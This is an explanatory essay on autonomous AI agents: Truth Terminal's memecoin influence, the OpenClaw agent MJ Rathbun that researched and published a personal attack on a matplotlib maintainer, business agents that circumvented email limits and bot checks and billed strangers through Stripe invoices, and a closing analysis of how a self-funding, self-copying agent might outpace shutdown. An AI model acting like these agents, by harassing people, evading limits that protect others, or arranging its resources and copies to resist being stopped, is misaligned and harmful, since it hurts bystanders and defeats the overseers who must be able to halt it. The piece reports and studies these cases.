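On 20 October, Truth Terminal misspelled "groups" as "grouops". Many traders believed that a language model would not make such a mistake, decided that a person must be writing the posts, and sold their GOAT. The Defiant reports that the price fell by nearly 60%, to $0.21. *GOAT Meme Coin Plummets 50% Amid Doubts Over AI-Driven 'Terminal of Truths'* (Hoang, 2024) reports a fall from $0.40 to $0.20, presumably measured from a later point in the decline. Ayrey replied that a language model predicts what comes next in a text, and that this one's spelling got worse the longer it read Twitter, as it began to imitate what it had seen.

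His explanation is plausible, and the misspelling was never much evidence of a human author. Judging by the price movements, about half of what buyers were paying for GOAT depended on their belief that a machine wrote the posts. The statement that reassured them also disclosed that Ayrey controlled the wallet, but the price still recovered. It was back at $0.39 when The Defiant wrote about it and had reached a new high of $0.85 by 25 October. Traders apparently cared very little about who controlled the wallet or picked the drafts.

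The second test came in late October 2024, when someone hacked Ayrey's account. Many people had already tried to get the bot to send them money by prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text that a model will read. Lazar considered this pointless, because the bot could act only through Ayrey, and prompt injection presumably wouldn't work on a person. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that the hacker was a man in Australia who was "rugging people", that is, luring buyers into a coin and then running off with their money, and who lost the proceeds in online casinos. After the hack, people moved Truth Terminal's funds to new wallets, which the bot could not have done itself.

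Strangers could still manipulate what the bot wrote. It once posted about a token after an account threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey could also redirect the bot. He eventually added a filter that reduced its exchanges about cryptocurrency, the subject that had made it famous.

The third test was a private sale of Fartcoin, another memecoin that the bot's posts had inspired. Truth Terminal's wallet held some Fartcoin, and Ayrey announced the sale around January 2025, when the coin's total market value reached $2.4 billion. The sale took place off the exchanges, which avoids pushing down the public price in the way described above. According to Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*, Ayrey made it a condition that the tokens be "held responsibly". The bot could not find a buyer, agree terms or sign the transfer, so someone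 had to do these things for it. It may have had a say, since Lazar describes Ayrey as acting on the bot's behalf after consulting it, but Ayrey decided when to consult it and whether to follow its answer.

The report on CryptoRank took the sale as a sign that "even AI agents" might not hold their tokens for the long term, and then added that humans control the wallets of all AI agents. The second remark undercuts the first. (It was also too sweeping as a general rule, because some agents do hold their own keys.)

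### The foundation

In January 2025, Ayrey set up the legal entity he had planned, a foundation. According to ChainCatcher's report on the announcement, the foundation would manage Truth Terminal's intellectual property and the assets in its wallet, protect the bot from outside interference, and provide legal and development support. Ayrey regarded this structure as temporary and eventually aimed to make Truth Terminal an autonomous entity. Pirate Wires reports that the foundation lets the bot enter into contracts with the help of human custodians.

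If the foundation works as described, Ayrey has given up some of his power over the money to other people. The model is more like a beneficiary, whose interests the custodians are supposed to serve but whose instructions they can refuse. Pirate Wires reports that the bot repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money. A system that treated the model's output as binding would have paid him, defeating the foundation's stated purpose of protecting the bot.

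The same profile is the most recent detailed account of the bot's situation. The bot was still running, with the cryptocurrency filter in place, and it talked with people who study AI consciousness and child development in a forum at Upward Spiral, Ayrey's research lab. Ayrey hoped that these conversations would teach it kinder values, and that it might later choose to invest in the lab and sit on his board.

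### Influence without custody

The evidence so far favours the sceptics, who see Truth Terminal as a man using an unusual writing tool, but Ayrey has a serious reply. He told Agnew that, by being funny and memorable, the bot "has persuaded me" to act on its behalf. In posts from October 2024 that IQ.wiki reproduces, he describes a misaligned language model that talked a human into giving it an X account and building tools for it. He added that letting the bot make payments would be "the least interesting part" of the project. People who held keys did act after reading the bot's posts, so in his view, asking who held the key misses how the bot got things done.

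Truth Terminal had a good deal of influence over money without custody of it. It could not move money on its own, but its output led other people to move theirs. This did not require giving the bot any credentials. Andreessen sent it $50,000, an anonymous stranger created a coin based on its favourite joke, and thousands of traders bought the coin, whose total market value reached $1.3 billion at one point.

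Truth Terminal was Ayrey's agent in the software sense, but Lazar also calls Ayrey "the agent's agent", the human who carried out in the world what the bot could only write about. Lazar does not conclude that the bot was in charge. He says that humans were involved in its rise and that a person made GOAT. He is most interested in how many parties contributed. Swarms of automated accounts on X look for popular memes and promote coins based on them. They first focused on another AI account, Fi, whose coin failed. Fi then had an exchange with Truth Terminal, which drew attention to Truth Terminal as well, and the person asking for a wallet address appeared soon afterwards. Lazar thinks that GOAT's rise came partly from these systems triggering one another, and that no one could have predicted it by studying any one of them alone.

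It is difficult to judge how far the bot persuaded Ayrey. He had his own reasons to help it, including publicity for his research and, later, a GOAT holding worth more than $800,000. He had also trained the bot on his own conversations, so its jokes were likely to appeal to him. In the interview with Agnew, he warned that people talking to chatbots do not realise they are "speaking to a mirror of sorts". Because he trained the bot on his own words and picked the drafts he liked best, he may have been persuaded mostly by himself. He was also free to stop, since the bot wrote that it did not want to be deleted but had no way to prevent him from deleting it.

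The effect on the market is better evidence of influence, because the traders had not built the bot and most of them had never met Ayrey. But they bought GOAT because they expected others to buy it, so the bot was not exactly manipulating them. A talking machine with a vulgar religion was a good focus for that expectation, as was a baby hippopotamus in a Thai zoo, whose namesake coin was worth $90 million around the same time. Neither had custody of the money, but the bot could answer people, ask for money, name a coin and post an address. Ayrey also thought that the audience's reactions were shaping the character it played, which would mean it could adapt to them.

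This kind of influence is weaker than custody because it depends on other people continuing to go along with it. An agent with its own key can pay a server bill even after everybody has lost interest in it, whereas Truth Terminal would have needed Ayrey's agreement to pay one the day after it became a millionaire. But safeguards that restrict only what an agent can do directly do not stop it from influencing people. Lazar discusses limits on AI agents' transactions, such as caps on their speed or restrictions on their hours, and expects that clever agents with clever human proxies would find ways to profit within them. Such limits would not have constrained Truth Terminal at all, because it made no transactions. A forecasting question only about whether an AI controlled a wallet would not have covered most of what Truth Terminal did.

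Ayrey kept control of Truth Terminal, but neither he nor anyone else controlled the market that grew up around it. He could have blocked the bot's endorsement of GOAT, deleted it a minute later or shut the bot down for good. Once people were trading the coin, however, he could not withdraw it, because he had not issued it and held only a tiny share of the supply. Switching off Truth Terminal in November 2024 would have ended its posts, but people would still have been trading several hundred kinds of token.

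## What did agents left unsupervised in 2026 do?

Andy Ayrey read Truth Terminal's posts and chose among its drafts. The best-known released agents of 2026 had more ordinary jobs and less attentive operators. One was supposed to fix bugs in scientific software, and several others to make money. Their operators did not ask them to hurt anyone, but the bug-fixing agent published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer, and two of the money-making agents billed strangers who had ordered nothing. The operators could have stopped these agents at any time, but they learned what the agents were doing only after it had reached other people.

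### MJ Rathbun and its operator

The bug-fixer called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, a free personal AI assistant that people install on their own computers. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, took apart a version from that February. A central process runs all the time, passing messages from apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram to a language model and carrying out the model's tool calls, which can include running commands, editing files and controlling a web browser. Unlike Codex, an OpenClaw agent can start work without a message from anyone, because it keeps a list of scheduled tasks (cron jobs) and a file of things to check periodically.

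An OpenClaw agent's personality comes from SOUL.md, a text file that the agent can edit and that becomes part of the model's instructions. The default version includes the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." OpenClaw also has an approval gate for risky actions.

MJ Rathbun's operator, who has stayed anonymous, described the setup in a statement to Scott Shambaugh, the programmer the agent had attacked. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward* (2026) reproduces much of the statement. The operator ran the agent on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from their personal files, and gave it its own accounts. They switched between models from several companies, so no one company saw everything the agent was doing.

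The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in open-source scientific software and submit the fixes. The operator told it to schedule reminders for almost everything, including checking for mentions on GitHub (a site where developers share and discuss code), finding new projects and answering comments. It also had to blog frequently about its work so that the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages.

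The operator called the project "a kind of social experiment" and said they gave the agent very little guidance. Most of their messages were five to ten words long, such as "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on one of its contributions, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent was still bringing some decisions to a human, and by telling it not to, the operator in effect removed an approval step, much as ChaosGPT's operator had done with continuous mode.

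### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 the agent submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing graphs. People download it about 130 million times a month. The agent was responding to a task the project had labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain the library, closed the contribution. Matplotlib had been getting a lot of poor AI-written code and now required a human who could show that they understood each change.

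The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's account of what followed. The agent researched his past contributions, searched the internet for personal information about him, and published a post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The roughly 1,100-word post accused him of prejudice, attributed his decision to insecurity and fear of competition, and got some facts wrong. The agent then linked to the post in the matplotlib discussion and told him to "Judge the code, not the coder." In a second post, it listed what it had learned, including "Fight back".

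The agent later apologised, both in the discussion and on its blog, and went on submitting code to other projects.

Shambaugh already knew that an AI agent had written the attack, and he spent hours that day writing a reply. He thought the attack had been ineffective against him but would work on somebody with more to hide. It did persuade some readers, and he estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) adds that these comments appeared mainly where people had linked directly to the agent's blog, rather than to Shambaugh's account or the original discussion.

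### Did a human order it?

A reader named Robert Lehmann showed Shambaugh how to extract the public activity record of the agent's GitHub account. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – Forensics and More Fallout* reports that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 straight hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack appeared about 8 hours in. Shambaugh considered the pattern good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

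Others were less sure that the agent had acted on its own. Commenting on *Malicious AI*, a post on Schneier's security blog (Schneier, 2026), Daniel Feenberg objected that nobody could know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but pointed out that it was also trivial to prompt one to do it. After the operator came forward, Shambaugh published odds on three explanations.

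| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Main evidence he gives for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or review | 75% | 59 hours of continuous activity; research and writing too fast for a person; the agent apologised and attacked nobody else; the operator's statement and the agent's posts give the same personality file |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous and may have invented the statement; they could message the agent throughout; they waited six days to come forward and may have wanted attention |
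| A human wrote it while posing as an AI | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before; an early study attributed 54% of activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to humans |

Some of this evidence does less work than it seems to. Evidence E changes the odds between two explanations only if one of them makes it more likely than the other:

odds after E = odds before E × P(E | agent acted unprompted) / P(E | operator ordered it)

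The 59-hour log is strong evidence against a human impostor, who would have had to sleep, but it barely helps distinguish an unprompted attack from an ordered one. If the operator had typed one sentence telling the agent to go after Shambaugh, the agent would still have researched and written at machine speed and carried on through the night. The log would look nearly the same, so the last fraction is close to 1. The same goes for the obviously AI-written style of the posts.

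Shambaugh's odds of 75 to 20 between those two explanations must therefore rest mainly on motive and testimony. There was little reason to expect the post to go viral, and a troll would probably have attacked more than one person. The attack also stayed online after the apology, which suggested to him that no operator was present. These points are reasonable, but none is decisive. A cryptocurrency token named RATHBUN appeared an hour or two after the story started going viral, which would have given somebody a motive, but Shambaugh thinks opportunists unconnected to the operator probably made it.

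The testimony is weaker. The operator denied directing the attack or reading it before it was posted, but had an obvious interest in saying so. One line of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", almost certainly because a "not" is missing. The agent wrote in a GitHub comment that its operator's guidance had come only after the incident, which fits the operator's story. But the same comment said that the agent had been deployed by itself, and Shambaugh advised against giving the comment much weight. An operator can also tell an agent what to write about its operator.

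Shambaugh also splits the 75% between two possibilities for who wrote the personality file. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech, not "stand down" when it was right, and not be "an asshole". Shambaugh found the file remarkably tame, with none of the elaborate tricks people normally use to get around a model's safeguards. Still, these instructions gave the agent some encouragement to treat a rejected contribution as a fight.

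The operator may have written the combative lines, which would make the attack a fairly predictable result of carelessness. Or the lines may be the agent's own, since the file ended with an invitation for the agent to update the text as it learned who it was. Some lines have human-looking mistakes, like "Your a" and "1st ammendment", and others read like AI prose. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech had appeared, although the file also included an instruction to report any changes. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator and the agent both contributed.

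### What could have settled the question

An OpenClaw installation keeps records that bear on this dispute. Gruber and Hilgert found that the program saves a transcript of each session, with the user's messages, the model's tool calls and their results, and any reasoning the model's provider reveals. It records scheduled tasks separately. An investigator could work backward from the command that published the attack to see whether it followed a message from the operator, a scheduled task or only the agent's own reasoning.

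The transcripts also record an agent's edits to its own files. If "Don't stand down" was in SOUL.md but the transcripts showed no edit adding it, the operator probably typed it.

Gruber and Hilgert sort an agent's actions into four classes: those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those the agent initiated, and those that are indeterminate because the evidence doesn't support any of the other three. Even if the operator's statement is entirely true, the attack on Shambaugh arguably belongs in the second class. The operator had told the agent to blog about its dealings on GitHub and to answer comments without asking, and its personality file included an instruction to push back. Nobody told it to attack a maintainer, but "autonomous" suggests that the agent departed further from the operator's wishes than it did.

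Such records have gaps. OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours, and some providers return only a summary of a model's reasoning. When an agent hands work to a helper agent, the helper's transcript labels the instruction as coming from a "user", so that label does not prove a human was involved. The operator also owns the disk and can alter what is on it. Gruber and Hilgert mention one sign of tampering, a tool call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript, but an investigator can check for it only before the logs are deleted. Authentic transcripts could show that an operator ordered something, but it is much harder to show that no operator did, because an incriminating message may have been removed.

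Shambaugh had publicly asked for the history of MJ Rathbun's personality file. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable". Each company whose model the operator used may have kept the prompts it received. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* still lists both the operator and the underlying model as unidentified.

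### Six more days

The deletion shows at least that the operator could stop the agent. They left it running for six days after the attack, and The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* notes that they never explained why. They knew about the trouble for at least part of that time, because the agent had messaged them about the negative feedback. By their own account, they replied only, "you should act more professional". Shambaugh suspects that they were too interested in the experiment to end it. The agent went quiet after he asked the operator to shut it down.

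The operator could have intervened at any point. If they are telling the truth, they were not paying attention when the attack appeared. After the agent told them about the reaction, they chose not to intervene.

Nguyen and colleagues come close to disagreeing. They use the case to test a checklist of 20 conditions under which nobody can be held accountable for an AI system, and find 17 present. One is that humans could not keep up, since the agent went from submitting code to publishing an attack "faster than any oversight could intervene". That is true of someone who reads the blog afterwards, but requiring approval before publication would make the agent wait for a human. This agent had been consulting its operator about comments until the operator told it not to.

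Their argument is stronger for everyone else. The agent used a human-sounding name on GitHub, on its blog and on X, and it was the only party anyone could see. Nguyen and colleagues say the operator was unidentifiable for over a week, while Shambaugh says the operator came forward after six days. Until then, Shambaugh could only post an appeal asking OpenClaw users to check whether the agent was theirs. He pointed out that no central company could shut down agents like this one, which run on free software already installed on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. GitHub hosted the agent's account and its blog, so it could have removed the attack and cut the agent off from the projects it was pestering, but the program would have kept running.

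### Bottleneck Labs gives agents real money

The operator's identity and intentions are much clearer in two experiments by Bottleneck Labs. The lab's *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes the first, from July 2026. The lab set up an agent called Saul, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and gave it 24 hours to run a company. Saul got an unlocked Mac mini, an email address, $250 in a bank account and a $100 virtual card. The company's product was GutCheck, an iPhone toilet diary app for people with irritable bowel syndrome.

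The lab summarises the prompt as "Grow this business as much as possible, now." The full instructions were harsher, according to *GPT-5.6当老板* (褚, 2026), a report from the Chinese edition of the technology site InfoQ. They told Saul that this was the company's final evaluation, that the company would close for good without significant growth in revenue and users, and that any unspent money would be worthless. The lab's software also sent Saul the message "continue" at intervals to keep it working.

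Saul made some useful changes to the app's code and then spent most of the day looking for customers. Bot detectors and login errors kept it from posting on sites like Reddit and from buying ads. So it paid a testing service $99.50 for 50 testers, to raise the user count, and offered them an incentive to buy the app. It sent a lot of emails to people who had signed up to try early versions. It also asked Jeffrey Roberts, who founded a support group for patients, whether it could promote the app on his forum. He agreed, but an anti-bot check blocked Saul from posting, so Saul talked him into posting for it.

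In the last 12 hours, Saul changed the app's price six times and finally made it free. Saul had also lost three hours when Chrome used up all the computer's memory, a problem it never detected.

GutCheck went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue. Saul spent $99.50 of its $350, and the $447 loss in the lab's headline presumably includes the cost of running the model. The run ended at its time limit, and the lab wrote that it was not impressed enough to let Saul continue.

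Bottleneck Labs then tested seven models and published the results on 5 September in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Each agent had its own Mac mini, $300 in a bank account, an email address, an account with the payment company Stripe, and 72 hours. This time the agents had no existing business to run. The prompt, as the lab quotes it, was "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

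An agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 started a service that audited people's public code. It emailed free reports to the code's owners until it hit its email provider's sending limit, then paid for a second provider and sent 113 more messages before that one blocked it too. It then noticed that Stripe emails a customer whenever a business issues an invoice, and that its own limits did not apply to those emails. It sent 50 invoices to people who had not ordered anything, for between $49 and $599 each and $12,350 in total. In its reasoning, the agent considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and decided that it was "a legitimate sales action".

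An agent running on xAI's Grok 4.5 sold résumé rewrites. It collected about 780 email addresses from threads on the forum Hacker News where people were looking for work, and one recipient complained of getting about three messages a day. When it reached its own email limit, it got around the limit in the same way. It sent $81 in invoices, bringing the total to $12,431.

Most of the other agents did much less. Almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time, and one running on Meta's Muse slept for over 40 hours straight. Together the seven agents attracted 11 genuine visitors and no customers. Their only income was $5 that the Grok agent had paid itself. They spent about $360 of their $2,100, and the lab paid about $2,800 more to run the models, so none of them was close to covering its costs.

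The lab halted the Qwen agent when it saw emails complaining about the spam, and voided the invoices. It also halted the Grok agent once it learned what the agent was doing. The lab had been recording everything, including screenshots, tool calls and the models' reasoning, so there is no doubt about what the agents did, unlike in the case of MJ Rathbun. But the recordings did not alert anyone in time. The lab should have expected trouble, since it had written after the July run that giving Saul an email address "might have been a mistake".

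These results are useful as examples but are weak evidence of how often agents behave this way. The lab reports one run in July and one run per model in the second experiment, so a different start might have produced a well-behaved Qwen agent and a spamming Muse agent. Two of the seven agents sent uninvited invoices. Even if the seven were a random sample of such agents, which they aren't, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 4% to 71%. The lab also benefits from a dramatic result. It wrote the prompts, picked the highlights, and invites readers to subscribe for its next experiment. Its headline calls all 2,797 emails spam, but its table lists them only as emails sent, and some may have been ordinary correspondence. The lab did publish the full records of the second experiment so that others can check them.

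### A later test with stricter rules

Andon Labs, which also has AI agents run real businesses, tried something similar with newer models at the end of November 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, email and a web browser, and its agent could start helper agents.

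Andon's rules were much more specific than Bottleneck's one-line prompts. They required delivery within 24 hours and easy refunds, and they banned cold outreach, meaning unsolicited messages to potential customers. Bottleneck's agents had caused nearly all their trouble through such messages.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists losses for all 15 businesses. A seller of funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503, and a Christmas business called Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first because it lost the least, an average of $89 per business. It made no sales and spent only about $65 per business on advertising. An unsupervised agent that does very little can look better than one that tries, as did the agents that slept through Bottleneck's experiment.

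Andon has an interest in the results, since the businesses ran on its platform for autonomous companies. Five businesses per model is a small sample, though better than one.

### Ordinary goals and late discovery

The agents of 2026 had goals that any employer might set, yet they did more harm to people than ChaosGPT had, partly because they were more capable and had more tools. MJ Rathbun could research a stranger and publish an essay about him, and Bottleneck's agents could send invoices through a real payment company.

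The agents' goals contributed too, because the agents kept running into barriers that protected other people. Matplotlib's rule about human contributors protects its volunteers' time, and limits on outgoing email protect people from spam. MJ Rathbun pressured the person enforcing the rule, and the Qwen agent found a channel the email limit did not cover. Their goals were ordinary rather than hostile, but they kept pursuing them after a considerate person would have stopped.

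Careless wording was enough to cause the harm, and careless operators are probably far more common than ones like ChaosGPT's. The operators arguably asked for this behavior, since Saul's instructions included a threat to close the company and MJ Rathbun was told to push back. Human salespeople also send unwanted emails when told to make as much money as they can. This is a fair reason not to call the agents malicious, but it makes little difference to the people who got the emails.

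It is unclear how often this happens. Agents that quietly fix bugs do not make the news, and with so many copies of OpenClaw in use, one famous attack is almost no evidence of how the typical agent behaves. But other incidents may go unreported, because most people who get an odd email from an AI agent will just delete it. The attack reminded Willison of December 2025, when agents in AI Village, a public experiment, wasted prominent open-source developers' time by sending them "acts of kindness".

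In the clearest cases, outsiders noticed the problem before the operators did. MJ Rathbun's operator learned of it when the agent passed on the complaints, and Bottleneck Labs heard from people who had received the Qwen agent's spam. An operator's ability to stop an agent is therefore less useful than it sounds. Bottleneck could end a run at any time, and it could void the invoices because nobody had paid them, but the job seekers on Hacker News had already received the emails.

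## Can a released agent reach a point where no one can stop it?

Someone could have stopped each of the agents described so far. MJ Rathbun's operator eventually deleted the agent's server, Bottleneck Labs halted two of its runs, and either OpenAI or the operator could have ended ChaosGPT. These agents kept running because nobody was stopping them. An agent that nobody could stop would be a much more serious problem.

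Qu and colleagues describe how a released agent might reach a point where no one can stop it. Their self-sovereign agent pays for and sustains its own operation without continuing human participation. It has to work without real-time oversight, get and spend its own resources, move or copy itself between machines, and adapt when conditions change. Copying is supposed to make shutdown by any single actor "practically difficult". This is a weaker claim than that no one can stop it, because several hosting companies and a government might be able to shut it down by acting together.

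The important steps on the four-level scale are Level 2, which an agent reaches when its expected revenue covers its operating cost, and Level 3, which it reaches when new copies appear faster than anyone removes the old ones.

### Can an agent pay its own bills?

The experiment that Bottleneck Labs published in September 2026 provides data on the first condition. Seven agents had 72 hours to make money. They spent roughly $3,160 on model calls and purchases and brought in no revenue, so the average agent lost about $150 a day.

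The lab paid for the model calls separately. If each agent had paid for them from its $300 bank account, the average agent would have run out of money in about two days, even though these agents were cheap to run because most of them were idle most of the time.

Newer models came closer to covering their costs in Andon Labs' test at the end of November. Faisal reports that the 15 businesses took in $825.91 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of computing. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and took in $697.91. Its five businesses lost about $1,013 in total, so they spent about $1,711 and recovered 41% of it. Every sale came through Google Ads. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same ads and prices, it would have taken in about $1,640 and nearly broken even before paying for the model. Andon did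 not publish the model's cost, but model calls made up almost 90% of the cost in Bottleneck's experiment.

A longer trial had a similar result. The newsletter *$4,999 spent. $207 earned. 7 products. The Day 30 Report is live* describes a software company with eleven AI agents and one human board member, who set its direction. Over 30 days, the company spent about $24 on computing for every dollar it earned.

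Agents also waste money. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models money to spend on a client's behalf and tested them on 76 research questions and 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers. Nine of the models fell for a seller's trap at least once, usually by paying a repeat charge or more than the list price. Estimated waste, including the cost of running the model, ranged from $21 per $100 for Claude Fable 5.2 to almost $71 for GPT-6 Luna. At those rates, $100 worth of useful results costs between $127 and $342.

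Still, Qu and colleagues point out that an agent could get by on one narrow kind of work, or on occasional profitable periods, without being good at business in general. They mention a model whose developer reports running costs of about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week, and an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. An agent that combined the two would earn just enough to cover its running costs. But these are different systems, the earnings figure comes from a LinkedIn post, and a platform can stop paying somebody who floods it with articles.

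The condition also leaves out savings. An agent that costs C dollars a day and earns a smaller amount, R, can run for W/(C − R) days on savings of W dollars. The $50,000 that Marc Andreessen gave Truth Terminal would have kept one of Bottleneck's agents running for 11 months at $150 a day.

An agent could also cover its costs through fraud. The Qwen agent sent strangers unsolicited invoices, and payment of the largest, for $599, would have covered the average agent's costs for the whole run. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent trying to stay in business could drift into crime for this reason, even if its developer didn't intend it.

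### Can copies appear faster than anyone removes them?

A Level 2 agent stops when somebody shuts down the machine it runs on, however rich it is. Copies on other machines remove that weakness. Qu and colleagues write the second condition as λ_spawn > λ_takedown, meaning that copies appear faster than they disappear.

How quickly hosting companies remove copies of an agent can decide whether it spreads or dies out. Suppose each copy starts another every 10 days on average, and the companies remove each copy after an average of 20 days. The number of copies then grows by about 5% a day and doubles every two weeks. If the companies take an average of only 5 days, the number halves every week.

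An agent that meets the condition can still die out, especially early on. If copies appear and disappear independently at constant rates, a line that starts with one copy dies out with probability λ_takedown/λ_spawn, which is one half in the first example. With ten copies running, the chance is (1/2)^10, or less than one in a thousand, so such an agent is much easier to stop before it has spread.

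In practice, removals would not be independent, because a company that supplies the model to every copy could cut them all off at once. The takedown rate also depends on whether anyone is trying to remove the copies. If nobody has noticed them, the rate is close to zero and the agent easily meets the condition. An agent may therefore be spreading because nobody is trying to stop it, and it would have to survive a determined effort before anyone could conclude that it was hard to stop.

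### What a running agent depends on

An agent needs a model to choose its actions, a computer to run its program, and money to pay for both. Most agents also need accounts and a web address to reach people. Different parties control these resources.

| Layer | Who can cut it | What limits the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | The company that runs the model | It has to find the agent's account, and the agent may have another model to use |
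| Server | The hosting company or the machine's owner | It ends only the copies on that server |
| Wallet | Whoever holds the key, the issuers of some currencies, and exchanges | Many cryptocurrencies have no issuer that can freeze a wallet |
| Accounts | The platform, such as X, GitHub or Stripe | The program keeps running and may open another account |
| Domain | The registrar that manages the web address | The program keeps running without that address |

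An agent with only one supplier for anything essential is fairly easy to stop, because losing any essential layer stops it. Suppose an agent depends on all five layers, and each has a 90% chance of lasting the month. If the risks are independent, the agent has only a 59% chance of lasting the month. Adding a fallback at every layer, equally reliable and independent of the first, would raise that to 95%.

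Cutting off the model or the server immediately stops that copy of the agent. Losing an account or a domain only isolates the agent, though one that earns its money through a website would eventually be unable to pay for its server.

The wallet is the hardest layer to cut off, but it is less secure than its reputation suggests. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, explain that authorities can exert control where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money or goods. Issuers of stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency, can also freeze funds. Agents often pay in stablecoins, and those that Chen and colleagues tested spent USDC, which its issuer can freeze.

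Identity checks protect the accounts layer unevenly. In Andon's test, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. Fable refused to give a false one, so the birth-date requirement kept it out. GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf.

### Sealed hardware and private wallets

Some developers try to remove the operator's control with a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three protections that a computer system may offer. Confidentiality keeps its contents secret, integrity prevents tampering, and availability keeps it running. Sealed hardware can provide the first two, but it cannot keep a machine running after its owner turns it off.

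An operator who puts an agent's private key in such an environment may be unable to take the money back or change what the agent posts. The hardware can also issue a certificate showing which program produced a result. People who bought tokens because of Truth Terminal had to take Andy Ayrey's word for how it worked, and a certificate could have settled some of their doubts.

Sealed hardware protects whatever program the developer put inside. If that program has an off switch or accepts the developer's updates, the developer keeps control after it is sealed. Sealing can therefore take away an operator's power to redirect an agent while leaving several people able to stop it.

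A wallet by itself does even less to make an agent hard to stop. Allen and colleagues call it a common misconception in the field that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, and they distinguish two kinds of autonomy. Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on one's own perception and learning rather than on fixed rules. Execution autonomy is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. Today's agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy but often little execution autonomy. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, can be very hard to shut down even though it only follows fixed rules.

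A wallet provides neither kind. It lets an agent make payments without asking a person each time, which Allen and colleagues call automation. Bottleneck's agents could do that with ordinary bank accounts, and the lab could still halt them.

### Spore.fun

Spore.fun combined sealed hardware, wallets and reproduction in a public experiment. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which runs a network of computers with trusted execution environments, launched it on 25 December 2024. One of its rules was "AI must be created only by AI". Hu and Rong (2025) studied it in *Spore in the Wild* by collecting 17,214 posts from the original agent, tracing payments and interviewing two of the developers.

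Each agent started by issuing a memecoin and promoting it on X, and was supposed to pay for its computing from the proceeds. If the coin's total market value reached $500,000, the agent could create copies of itself with slightly altered settings. If the coin didn't reach that value in time, for example within 14 days, the agent was supposed to destroy itself.

The original agent created two agents, called Adam and Eve, and the next three generations had six, four and one members. By 18 May 2025 all 13 descendants were gone, but the original agent remained, with $114,072 in its wallet.

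Much of the damage came from other traders, known as snipers, who watched the wallets that funded new agents and bought each new coin as soon as it appeared, leaving little for ordinary buyers. The developers wrote a patch that spread the money over seven possible launches, then wrote another because the first annoyed legitimate buyers. The agents were supposed to survive without human help, but Hu and Rong consider these interventions crucial to the survival of later generations.

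The agents were also easy to influence. Sealed hardware kept outsiders from editing their memories directly, but the agents stored what people said to them on X, so anyone with an account could add to those memories. Trolls found that repeating an insult often enough would make an agent repeat it. Adam and Eve started with identical code, but after two weeks of different conversations, Adam rejected human involvement in its offspring while Eve welcomed it.

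Many people could still have ended the experiment. The developers had a kill switch that could terminate any agent. X limited how much each account could post, required a verified phone number from accounts using its developer tools, and could suspend bots it considered manipulative. Hu and Rong conclude that the agents' sovereignty was provisional.

Spore.fun is probably the best evidence that an agent can pay for its own computing for a while. Hu and Rong report that self-funding worked as designed, but they do not give the computing bills, and the income came from memecoin speculation, which soon dried up. The experiment provides little evidence about whether anyone could stop a spreading agent, because the market and the self-destruct rule eliminated the descendants before anyone had a reason to try to stop them.

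### Automaton and Buterin's objection

In February 2026, Sigil Wen announced on X that he had created the first AI able to pay its own way, improve itself and make copies of itself with no human involved. The description of the software, Conway Research's *Automaton*, includes the line "No human operator required," but a person still has to start it, name it and write its first instructions. The program then creates a wallet and works in a loop, switching to a cheaper model when money runs low and stopping when its balance reaches zero. It can edit its own code and pay for "child" agents.

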